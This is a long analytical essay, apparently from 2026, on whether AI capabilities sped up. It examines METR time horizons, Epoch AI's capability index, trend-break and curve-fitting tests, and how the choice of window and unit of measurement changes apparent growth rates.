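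Grace's data also suggest that not every jump should be dismissed as noise. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record temperature for superconductivity kept climbing quickly after the first ceramic superconductors. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, fast progress in a recent window may be the start of a faster trend, as some people believe of the first reasoning models.

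### When steady progress looks like a jump

Coarse sampling can make gradual change look sudden. Hunt's example is fossil sticklebacks that lost much of their armour. With samples 250 years apart, a model of adaptation fits the change very well, but with coarser samples it would look like a sudden jump between two periods of stasis. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, simulated evolution together with the limestone layers that would preserve it. Gradual directional change often looked punctuated in those layers. The distortion depended mainly on the longest gap in the rock, not on the total time missing.

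Wrong dates can have the same effect. Hohmann and colleagues describe foraminifera, tiny shelled sea creatures, that seemed to evolve unusually fast for 0.6 million years. The apparent burst came from a section of rock where sediment had built up slowly, so a thin layer held a long period of change. The burst disappeared when another researcher corrected the dates.

AI progress is similarly hard to date because the public sees it only on release dates. Suppose a developer's best system improves steadily by 2 doublings a year, and the developer releases a version every six months. Each release is one doubling better than the last. A three-month window shows 4 doublings per year if it includes a release and no growth otherwise, even though the underlying rate is always 2.

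A jump can also appear when gradual progress crosses a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, and according to Grace, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the record liner of 1909. But aeroplanes could not set an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. An AI benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks could hide gradual improvement in much the same way.

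More frequent measurements would help separate these explanations. If progress is steady, halving the time between measurements roughly halves each step, whereas a real jump stays almost the same size. For AI, measuring more often would require scores for unreleased models, dated by when developers finished training them. Agreement between METR's time horizons and the ECI could rule out a lucky score on one test, but not an effect of release schedules, because both measures date models by their release.

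Measuring more often cannot show whether a jump came from crossing a threshold. The Atlantic crossing record would have jumped in 1919 even if someone had checked it every day. Researchers would need to measure the underlying factors separately, such as an aeroplane's speed and range. For AI, they could record how far models get on tasks they fail to finish. If partial progress rose smoothly while the number of finished tasks jumped, the jump would come from the scoring rule, which counts only finished tasks.

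## Have AI capabilities sped up, or have the windows become shorter?

Both have probably happened. AI progress on programming and mathematics tests seems to have sped up in 2024, and the speed-up is not limited to comparisons between a short window and a long one. Its size is much less certain, with estimates from about 1.4 to 3 times. METR's doubling times from 2019 onward and from 2024 onward imply a factor of 2.2, but part of that comes from a change in METR's tasks and part from months of little measured progress just before the shortest window begins.

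### The same windows with different tasks

When METR revised its test in January 2026, it published doubling times for both the original and current tasks. Brackets show 95% intervals, which METR gave for three of the six figures.

| Counting from | Original 170 tasks | Current 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

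Shorter windows show faster growth on both the original and the current tasks, so the new tasks did not create the pattern, but they made it much stronger. On the original tasks, growth in doublings per year was 18% faster from 2023 onward than from 2019 onward, and 80% faster from 2024 onward. On the current tasks, those figures are 50% and 122%. Nearly two thirds of the current gap between the 2019 and 2023 rates, and about a third of the gap between the 2019 and 2024 rates, therefore appeared when METR changed the test.

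METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and then retested 14 of its 33 models. The two early versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. Lowering the start of a line and raising its end makes it steeper. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time fell from 172 days to 151, and about four fifths of that change came from GPT-4's lower score. (The 2019 figure barely moved, partly because METR did not retest its three oldest models and reused their old scores.)

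METR also switched to new testing software, which it found had a small effect overall, although GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR's main explanation for the different growth rates is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. If so, both columns can be right, because they give growth rates for somewhat different sets of tasks. METR considers the current set better.

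The start date matters too. On the original tasks, the first model of 2024 to set a record was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May, so the window "from 2024" begins more than four months into the year. GPT-4o scored 9.2 minutes, barely more than the 8.5 minutes of the GPT-4 version from the previous November. The doubling time from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 is 113 days, close to METR's fitted 109. Starting from the November GPT-4, six months earlier, raises it to 147 days. Growth from such a low starting point may also have been unusually easy, since Fithian finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models.

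### Rates between one model and the next

The table below splits the period from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 into windows that do not overlap, because nested windows hide changes within them. The rates are calculated from METR's current horizons, which are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The release dates come from Epoch AI. The standard errors are probably somewhat too large because they assume that the errors for any two models are independent.

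| From | To | Days | Doublings | Doublings per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) | 713 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 (16 April 2025) | 51 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| o3 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 113 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 109 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

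The shortest window, spring 2025, has by far the highest rate, equivalent to a doubling time of 50 days. If growth had accelerated steadily through 2025, the rates should have risen, but the most recent window has the lowest rate, about the same as METR's trend since 2019. The data are also too noisy to conclude that growth slowed, because the difference between the two rates (7.2 and 1.9 doublings per year) has a standard error of 4.8.

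Much of the spring burst on the ECI comes from starting with a model slightly below the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 and o3 scored 146.8, a rate of 37 points per year, or about 7 doublings per year at 5 points per doubling. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not hold the ECI record, because OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.3 ten weeks earlier. From o1 to o3, the rate was only 14 points per year, or about 3 doublings.

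Joining the three 2025 windows gives 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or 3.2 per year. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Every later model in the table came out after that paper, so the joined windows are a useful check on their suspicion. Growth was faster than the long-run 1.9 doublings per year, but with a standard error of 0.9 the difference could be chance. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt reached a similar view from fewer models, writing that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than in the past, but not much faster.

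The human times are another weak point, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. A systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025, as one of the measure's developers wrote in METR's January post on the limits of time horizons, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 50% too high and the earlier models' horizons are right, the 2025 rate falls from 3.2 doublings per year to 2.4, while the rate since GPT-4 falls only from 2.4 to 2.2.

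### Two-year windows

Windows of equal length on a fixed schedule allow a fairer comparison. The next table uses the records as of the end of 2021, 2023 and 2025, so both windows last two calendar years. The ECI rates come from the scores Epoch AI published with its December 2025 analysis. METR has no score for GPT-3 on its current tasks, so the last row uses GPT-3's original score, as METR does in its own trend since 2019.

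| Measure | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 8.4 points per year | 14.1 points per year | +68% |
| Time horizon, original tasks | 2.9 doublings per year | 2.5 doublings per year | −13% |
| Time horizon, current tasks | 2.3 doublings per year | 3.2 doublings per year | +41% |

The ECI shows a clear speed-up, but whether growth in time horizons sped up depends on the tasks used. GPT-4's score ends one window and starts the next, so lowering it reduces the growth rate in the first window and raises it in the second. One set of tasks gives a drop of 0.4 doublings per year between the windows, and the other gives a rise of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 with either set, so neither change is clearly different from zero.

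The result also depends on where the boundary between the windows falls. GPT-3 came out 1,020 days before the first GPT-4, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after it. On the original tasks, the rates for these two nearly equal windows are 1.85 and 2.13 doublings per year, a small speed-up where the calendar windows showed a slowdown. On the current tasks, they are 1.63 and 2.41. The first window is slower here because it includes all of the long wait after GPT-3, most of which fell before 2022.

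The ECI result also depends on GPT-4's score, which is published as 125.8 with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. If the true score were 131.5, the record would have risen equally fast in both windows. That value is near the top of the interval, so a real speed-up is more likely. By calendar year, the record rose by 9.6 points in 2022, 7.2 in 2023, 16.5 in 2024 and 11.7 in 2025. The peak in 2024 suggests a burst or a step up to a higher rate more than an acceleration that continued through 2025.

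### Looking for a trend break

The boundaries above are calendar dates or model release dates. In December 2025, Epoch AI instead estimated a boundary from the data. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores on the ECI, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons on the original tasks found growth 40% faster after a break in October 2024.

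Epoch AI compared the two-line model with a single line using two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The two-line model did better on both, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 to one. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, it did better about 90% of the time on the first score and 80% on the second. This evidence is good but not overwhelming, because trying thousands of dates for the bend makes it easier to fit chance variation than adding one ordinary parameter does. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

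Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. That date fits the October break in time horizons better than the April break in the ECI, whose 90% interval ends on 19 August, before any reasoning model was public.

The mismatch may come from requiring the lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September as well as faster growth afterwards, the later line would start above the earlier one, and the two lines would meet only at an earlier date. With Epoch AI's slopes, a jump of about 3 points would move the bend from September back to April. A model that allows a jump would avoid this problem.

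### Predicting later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes such a model in a larger test. A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely than a simple one, so the analysis judged curves by how well they predicted models released after the data used to fit them. It covered four measures from 2022 or later:

- the ECI, with a GPT-3.5 score that extends it back to March 2022
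- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on the current tasks
- a mathematics index, built from several contests and benchmarks in much the same way as the ECI
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code

On each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. Here y is the score and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pattern of progress |
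|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A different level and rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | One change of rate, if the data support it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
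| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, the straight line stands for ordinary exponential growth in minutes.

The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves, predicted the remaining scores, and repeated this to the end of the data. It measured the typical error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the six-month figure.

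Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because a frontier series can change when developers change their release habits. Twelve of the 17 ECI records in the December analysis date from 2024 and 2025, and only three from 2022 and 2023. One version kept only records, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third assigned each day the best score so far. The fourth connected successive records with straight lines, so that a period with many releases would not look faster just because new records were more frequent.

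On three of the four measures, the curves that allowed faster growth predicted later models better than the single straight line. The reasoning split performed best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held for all four versions of the data, so release frequency does not explain the acceleration.

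WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained reasoning models for such restricted conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

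The result is stronger evidence than a comparison of nested windows because a curve that merely followed a lucky recent score would have predicted the next models badly. However, nobody made the prediction in advance. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, and Epoch AI chose the split in 2026, when those models' success was already known. The three measures also cover many of the same models, so they are not three independent confirmations.

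The test also did not settle how fast progress is now. When Epoch AI left out individual observations or blocks of days to see whether the best curve changed, several other accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. Some of these curves imply that the rate changed once, in 2024, while others imply that growth is still speeding up.

METR's factor of 2.2 is therefore possible, but it is higher than most comparisons between periods give. The ECI shows a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 in two-year windows, and 1.85 when the rates before and after the best-fitting break are compared. Time horizons on the current tasks show a factor of about 1.4 in two-year windows. On the original tasks, comparing the rates before and after Epoch AI's break also gives 1.4, but two-year windows show no speed-up. The higher figure of two to three times comes from comparing reasoning models with other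 models, not one period with another.

### A curve that levels off

Six of Epoch AI's eight curves cannot show a slowdown, so the test mainly compared steady growth with accelerating growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) consider whether progress could slow. They agree that reasoning models drove recent progress but argue that the gains may soon run out.

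Their simplest model is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. They fitted one to the horizons of 15 record-setting AI models on METR's original tasks, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of 19 November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve and placed the inflection far in the future.

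The answers can differ this much because the early part of a sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. METR rejects the sigmoid for this reason, saying that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when growth has not yet visibly slowed. The answer also depends on how the curve is fitted. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for any model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes for this curve, so a ten-minute error counts equally for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was nearly three hours. As a result, the newest models largely determine the curve's shape.

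We can test the single sigmoid against later models by estimating its ceiling, which is twice its height at the inflection. METR's original horizons were about 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the height at the inflection in early June was about 100 minutes and the ceiling should be near 200. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and Cotra gives its horizon on the current tasks as about 12 hours. The interval for that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, well above the 200-minute ceiling, so the sigmoid failed within months.

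The main model in the paper is harder to rule out. It has separate sigmoids for a model's basic ability and for its reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. Because the two parts are multiplied, one technology can keep total growth going while another levels off. In a simplified example, three technologies each contribute one doubling per year. Total growth starts at three doublings per year and falls by one each time a technology reaches its limit. Growth can continue for a long time, but it eventually stops without new breakthroughs.

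Ge and colleagues estimate that basic ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. It fitted the existing horizons better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 204 against 340, but it has more parameters. They also measured the error on the same AI models they had used for fitting, which Epoch AI's test avoids. They acknowledge both problems and present the slowdown as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

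Time horizons can hardly test the predicted slowdown, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a 12-hour horizon is less than half a doubling below that limit. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, together with a measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A levelling-off in July would therefore have begun just after the measure lost its precision. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, which is evidence against a plateau.

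### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

The strongest claim of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have been advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of this increase.

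The faster period follows the slower one instead of forming part of it, so this comparison avoids the weakness of nested windows. The periods are also fairly similar in length, at about 12 and 19 months. The earlier period began around the break that Epoch AI found in 2024, so this would be a second speed-up.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on the AECI, a version of the ECI for Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7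 to 1.9 times.

Unreleased models may also distort the measured rate. A company can test a model before releasing it, so the model gets an earlier date than it would in a series based on public releases. If only the later part of a series includes such models, the line becomes steeper. If models at the end of a one-year window are dated two months early, the extra two months of progress would raise the measured rate by about a sixth. That is too little to explain a doubling, but enough to matter for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

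dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI chart with different sets of models and found that the choice changed the trend. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before matched the data quite well, and delaying the change of slope by ten weeks gave 1.69. This resembles the jump and faster growth that Epoch AI found for the first reasoning models. Without any Mythos models, the recent slope was about 35 points per year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models themselves. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the slopes cannot last. dprkay suspects that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026, and adds that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

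Data from everyday work suggest shorter horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside the companies. For 1 September 2026, an extrapolation from the ECI puts the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours for an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, so the internal horizon would be about 12 minutes.

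This gap would not affect the growth rate if it were constant, but Naam finds that it is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration may be confined to work that a computer can easily check. However, the window is only four months long. If the horizon estimate at each end had an error of half a doubling, the standard error of the growth rate would be about 2 doublings per year, more than METR's long-run growth rate.

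## Does the apparent speed depend on the unit of capability?

The apparent speed does depend on the unit, because a measure that gives more credit for some gains than for others can make steady progress look like acceleration. Longer windows and more accurate scores do not correct this, since the distortion comes from the scale.

### When equal steps mean equal gains

A ranking is enough to tell which of two models is better, but measuring a change in speed requires comparing the sizes of two gains. If progress was twice as fast in 2025 as in 2023, the gain in 2025 was twice as large. Establishing that requires an interval scale, on which a step of a given size means the same gain everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale, since the rise from 10° to 20° equals the rise from 70° to 80°. Like the ECI, it has an arbitrary zero point and unit.

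Suppose an AI capability rises by 1 unit each year for six years. A benchmark awards 10 points for each of the first four units and 20 points for each unit after that, perhaps because its designers wrote more questions at the level of the newest models.

| Window | True gain per year | Benchmark points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 to end of year 6 | 1 | 13.3 |
| Last three years | 1 | 16.7 |
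| Last two years | 1 | 20 |
| The two years before those | 1 | 10 |

The first three windows are nested, and the rate rises as they get shorter, as it does in METR's figures. Comparing windows of equal length, which helps to separate acceleration from noise, doesn't help here, because the last two years still look twice as fast as the two before them even though every measurement is perfect.

The general rule comes from calculus. If the score is s = g(C), where C is the true capability, then

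s″ = g′(C) · C″ + g″(C) · (C′)²

When capability rises at a constant speed, C″ is zero and only the second term remains, so the score accelerates wherever the scale gets steeper.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark scores exaggerate some differences in capability and compress others. It is less critical of METR's time horizons, because an hour of human work has meaning outside the test. But each additional hour may not be an equal step in difficulty for an AI model.

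### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's calculation assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. In their main model,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where p is the probability of success, α is the system's ability, θ is the difficulty of the task and β is a slope that all the systems share. The left side is the log-odds of success. Difficulty depends on the human time through a curve, with allowances for individual tasks and for families of similar tasks. METR in effect makes that curve a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend.

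The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A typical half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a typical two-minute one, which is why the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is so much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A flexible curve can bend to fit noise, so the fit was tested by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. The flexible curve predicted the results better than a straight line on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4.

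This therefore affects windows that include 2023 and 2024. The time horizon doubled 6.5 times from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, and 3.1 of those doublings were below 30 minutes. The window from 2019 includes the whole flat stretch, but only 3.9 of its about 13 doublings fall there. Windows that start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, avoid the flat stretch. If doublings below 30 minutes were easier, taking the minutes literally would overstate progress in 2023 and 2024 and so understate any later acceleration.

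METR's published horizons mostly avoid this problem. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, they almost reproduced METR's plot (R² = 0.996), while their own corrected horizons matched it less well. METR estimates each system's horizon from its results on all the tasks, which range from a few seconds to many hours, so a misfit between 2 and 30 minutes has little effect on the estimate. The growth rates in METR's plot are therefore close to growth rates in ability, and the flat stretch explains little of the gap between the 196-day and 89-day doubling times. However, for a system of GPT-4's generation, the published horizon may not be the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

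Even an R² of 0.996 allows some error in short windows. If the horizons are spread evenly over about 13 doublings, the typical mismatch between the two plots is about a quarter of a doubling. A mismatch of that size at one end of a window changes the rate by 0.04 doublings per year if the window is six years long, but by 1 doubling per year if it is three months long.

### Lewis's case against every scale

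Ability scores of this kind have equal steps in one sense. If β is 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2.72, which raises a system's chance of success from 27% to 50% on one task and from 50% to 73% on another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts this but denies that it gives an interval scale of capability, because the scale measures success at answering the questions in a test.

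The argument depends on how closely a test score tracks the trait it measures, and how closely that trait tracks the thing people care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, even if both links are loose. Concluding that the first person is 50% better would require both links to be almost exact, and Lewis finds no measure of AI for which they are.

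In the ECI, the S-shaped curve that converts capability into a benchmark score determines the sizes of the steps. The choice of curve matters little by itself. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted about equally well (R² = 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve). The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness, matters more. If the shape could change as benchmarks became harder, the same scores would be consistent with steady, accelerating or slowing growth in capability.

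Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The curves that the ECI fits to benchmarks from 2024 onward are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those it fits to older benchmarks. The index may therefore have started giving more weight to the strengths of reasoning models just as those models arrived.

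METR's tasks may have a similar break between short and long tasks. The shortest are single actions that take seconds, while the longer ones chain many steps together. If each step succeeds independently, raising its success rate from 95% to 98% raises the success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 67%. Models could therefore improve at a constant speed on single steps and still appear to speed up when they reach the longer tasks. The ECI and the time horizon would then share a distortion, so their agreement about 2024 would not be independent confirmation. This explanation would predict no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow curve, and WeirdML showed none.

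Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Old benchmarks may have shallow curves only because most of the models tested on them score near 100%, and the ECI may already adjust correctly for differences in steepness. One test would be to score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects the acceleration would weaken only mildly, but would not take its survival as proof that it was real. If Lewis is right about the result, newly chosen benchmarks explain only a small part of the acceleration, unless the older ones are biased in the same direction. The objection does more to weaken the agreement between the two measures than to show that either is wrong.

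Some readers answered that other sciences manage without a perfect scale. One pointed out that temperature scales based on different physical effects can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, and that engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they need. Epoch AI's test of accelerating curves partly meets this standard, because those curves predicted later scores better than a straight line did. But the predicted outcomes were only scores, and a faster rise in the ECI does not necessarily bring a faster rise in useful work.

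Another question is whether capability is proportional to the time horizon in minutes. Lewis notes that one set of estimates gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single version update would be a larger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Someone who helped build METR's test had already answered an earlier version of this point in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*. The commenter argued that a doubled horizon need not feel twice as good, because the user steps in half as often but has more code to understand each time, and guessed that a doubling might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of about 1.2.

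If each doubling of the horizon multiplies working speed by 1.2, the 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would speed up work 3.3 times, although the horizon grew about ninetyfold. A period with twice as many doublings per year would still have twice the growth rate in working speed, so the comparison between windows would stay the same. Lewis's example therefore counts against treating minutes as capability, but it is a much weaker objection to comparing slopes on a logarithmic axis. That comparison fails only if a doubling speeds up work more at some horizons than at others, and the 1.2 is too rough a guess to show whether it does.

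Lewis prefers narrower questions with concrete answers, such as how much customers will pay for a better model. Such measures have natural units, but they tend to lag behind the capabilities.

### One survey, two very different speeds

The choice of unit can change the apparent speed by a factor of ten, even with the same data. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to realistic work tasks. The 12,078 tasks came from a US government list of job tasks, and the raters had experience in the relevant occupation. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

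For the best models of each period, the fitted relationship is

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 · log₁₀(T) + 0.411 · R

where T is the human time in minutes and R is the model's release date in years after January 2023. Doubling the task length adds 0.301 to log₁₀(T), which lowers the log-odds by 0.093. Newer models gain 0.411 a year, so they make up for a doubling in 0.093 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. On METR's kind of measure, this is very fast progress.

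The same equation gives a much slower pace for the failure rate. At a success rate of p, the time it takes to halve failures at the current pace is

0.693 / (0.411 · p) years

The failure rate takes 2.8 years to halve when p is 61% and 2.2 years when p is 77%. Mertens and colleagues report about 2.2 to 2.8 years for tasks of 5 minutes to 24 hours. Halving the failure rate therefore takes roughly ten to twelve times as long as doubling the task length.

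The choice of unit also affects whether progress appears to be speeding up. The table shows a single task as models improve, with the log-odds rising by a constant 0.411 a year.

| Success rate | Gain in success per year | Time to halve failures | Time to double task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.9 percentage points | 2.8 years | 2.7 months |
| 80% | 6.6 percentage points | 2.1 years | 2.7 months |
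| 95% | 2.0 percentage points | 1.8 years | 2.7 months |

Progress slows down when measured in percentage points, speeds up in halvings of the failure rate, and stays constant in doublings of task length. A short recent window would therefore show slower progress than a long one in percentage points and faster progress in halvings of the failure rate, even if the data had no noise and the underlying trend had not changed.

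The doubling time is so short because success hardly depends on task length in this survey. At a success rate of 60%, doubling the length lowers it by only about 2 percentage points, so a small improvement in the models greatly increases the length of task they can complete at that rate. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed the software tasks of Kwa and colleagues and found a slope of −1.08. With that slope instead of the survey's −0.308, the same yearly gain in log-odds would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. With a slope a tenth as steep as the survey's, the doubling time would be about eight days. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

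Errors in the reported task lengths could make the slope too shallow, but in simulations the typical error had to be a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into the one Mertens and colleagues found across all models. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed the slope only to −0.99, which didn't close the gap. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. Much of METR's test consists of technical problems with definite answers, while the survey covers open-ended written work. The survey also supplied all the necessary information in each prompt and limited answers to 700 words, so it may miss the difficulties of long projects that involve other people or many files.

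### Time horizons outside METR's tasks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to other benchmarks and to self-driving cars. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were doubling every 2 to 6 months, or 2 to 6 times a year. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled about 0.6 times a year. The fastest rate is about ten times the slowest, whereas METR's rates for the windows starting in 2019 and 2024 differ by a factor of 2.2.

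Part of that range is probably a real difference in progress, and METR used a separate method for the cars, so the tenfold gap reflects more than the choice of unit. Still, a doubling time has to be stated with its domain as well as its start date. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates, so a low level of capability does not imply slow growth.

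METR's check on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, isolates the effect of the method better because it compares two estimates for the same models and dates. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to assume how steeply success falls with task length, using the typical slope from its own tasks. On LiveCodeBench it could also estimate the slope from the results. That slope was much steeper than the assumed one, so the assumption turned modest gains in score into large gains in horizon and made growth look faster.

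METR abandoned the time-horizon measure for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend to a 50% success rate would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the comparison. METR excludes a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, that factor is only about 1.10 in the overall fit. If it is similar for individual models, METR's rule would exclude the survey, and its 2.7-month doubling time should not be compared with METR's 89 days as evidence of faster progress.

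Time horizons may also become harder to interpret at the top of the scale. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* mentions the argument that an AI with fully general human-level ability would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If so, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, and the unit would make doubling times keep shrinking as models approached that level, even if the underlying ability rose at a constant speed.

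## How far can growth figures from a few months be trusted?

Growth figures from a few months are poor guides to how fast growth will continue. Most of the famous ones were too high, because striking figures attract more attention, but some less famous ones were much too low.

### Training compute before and after AlphaGo Zero

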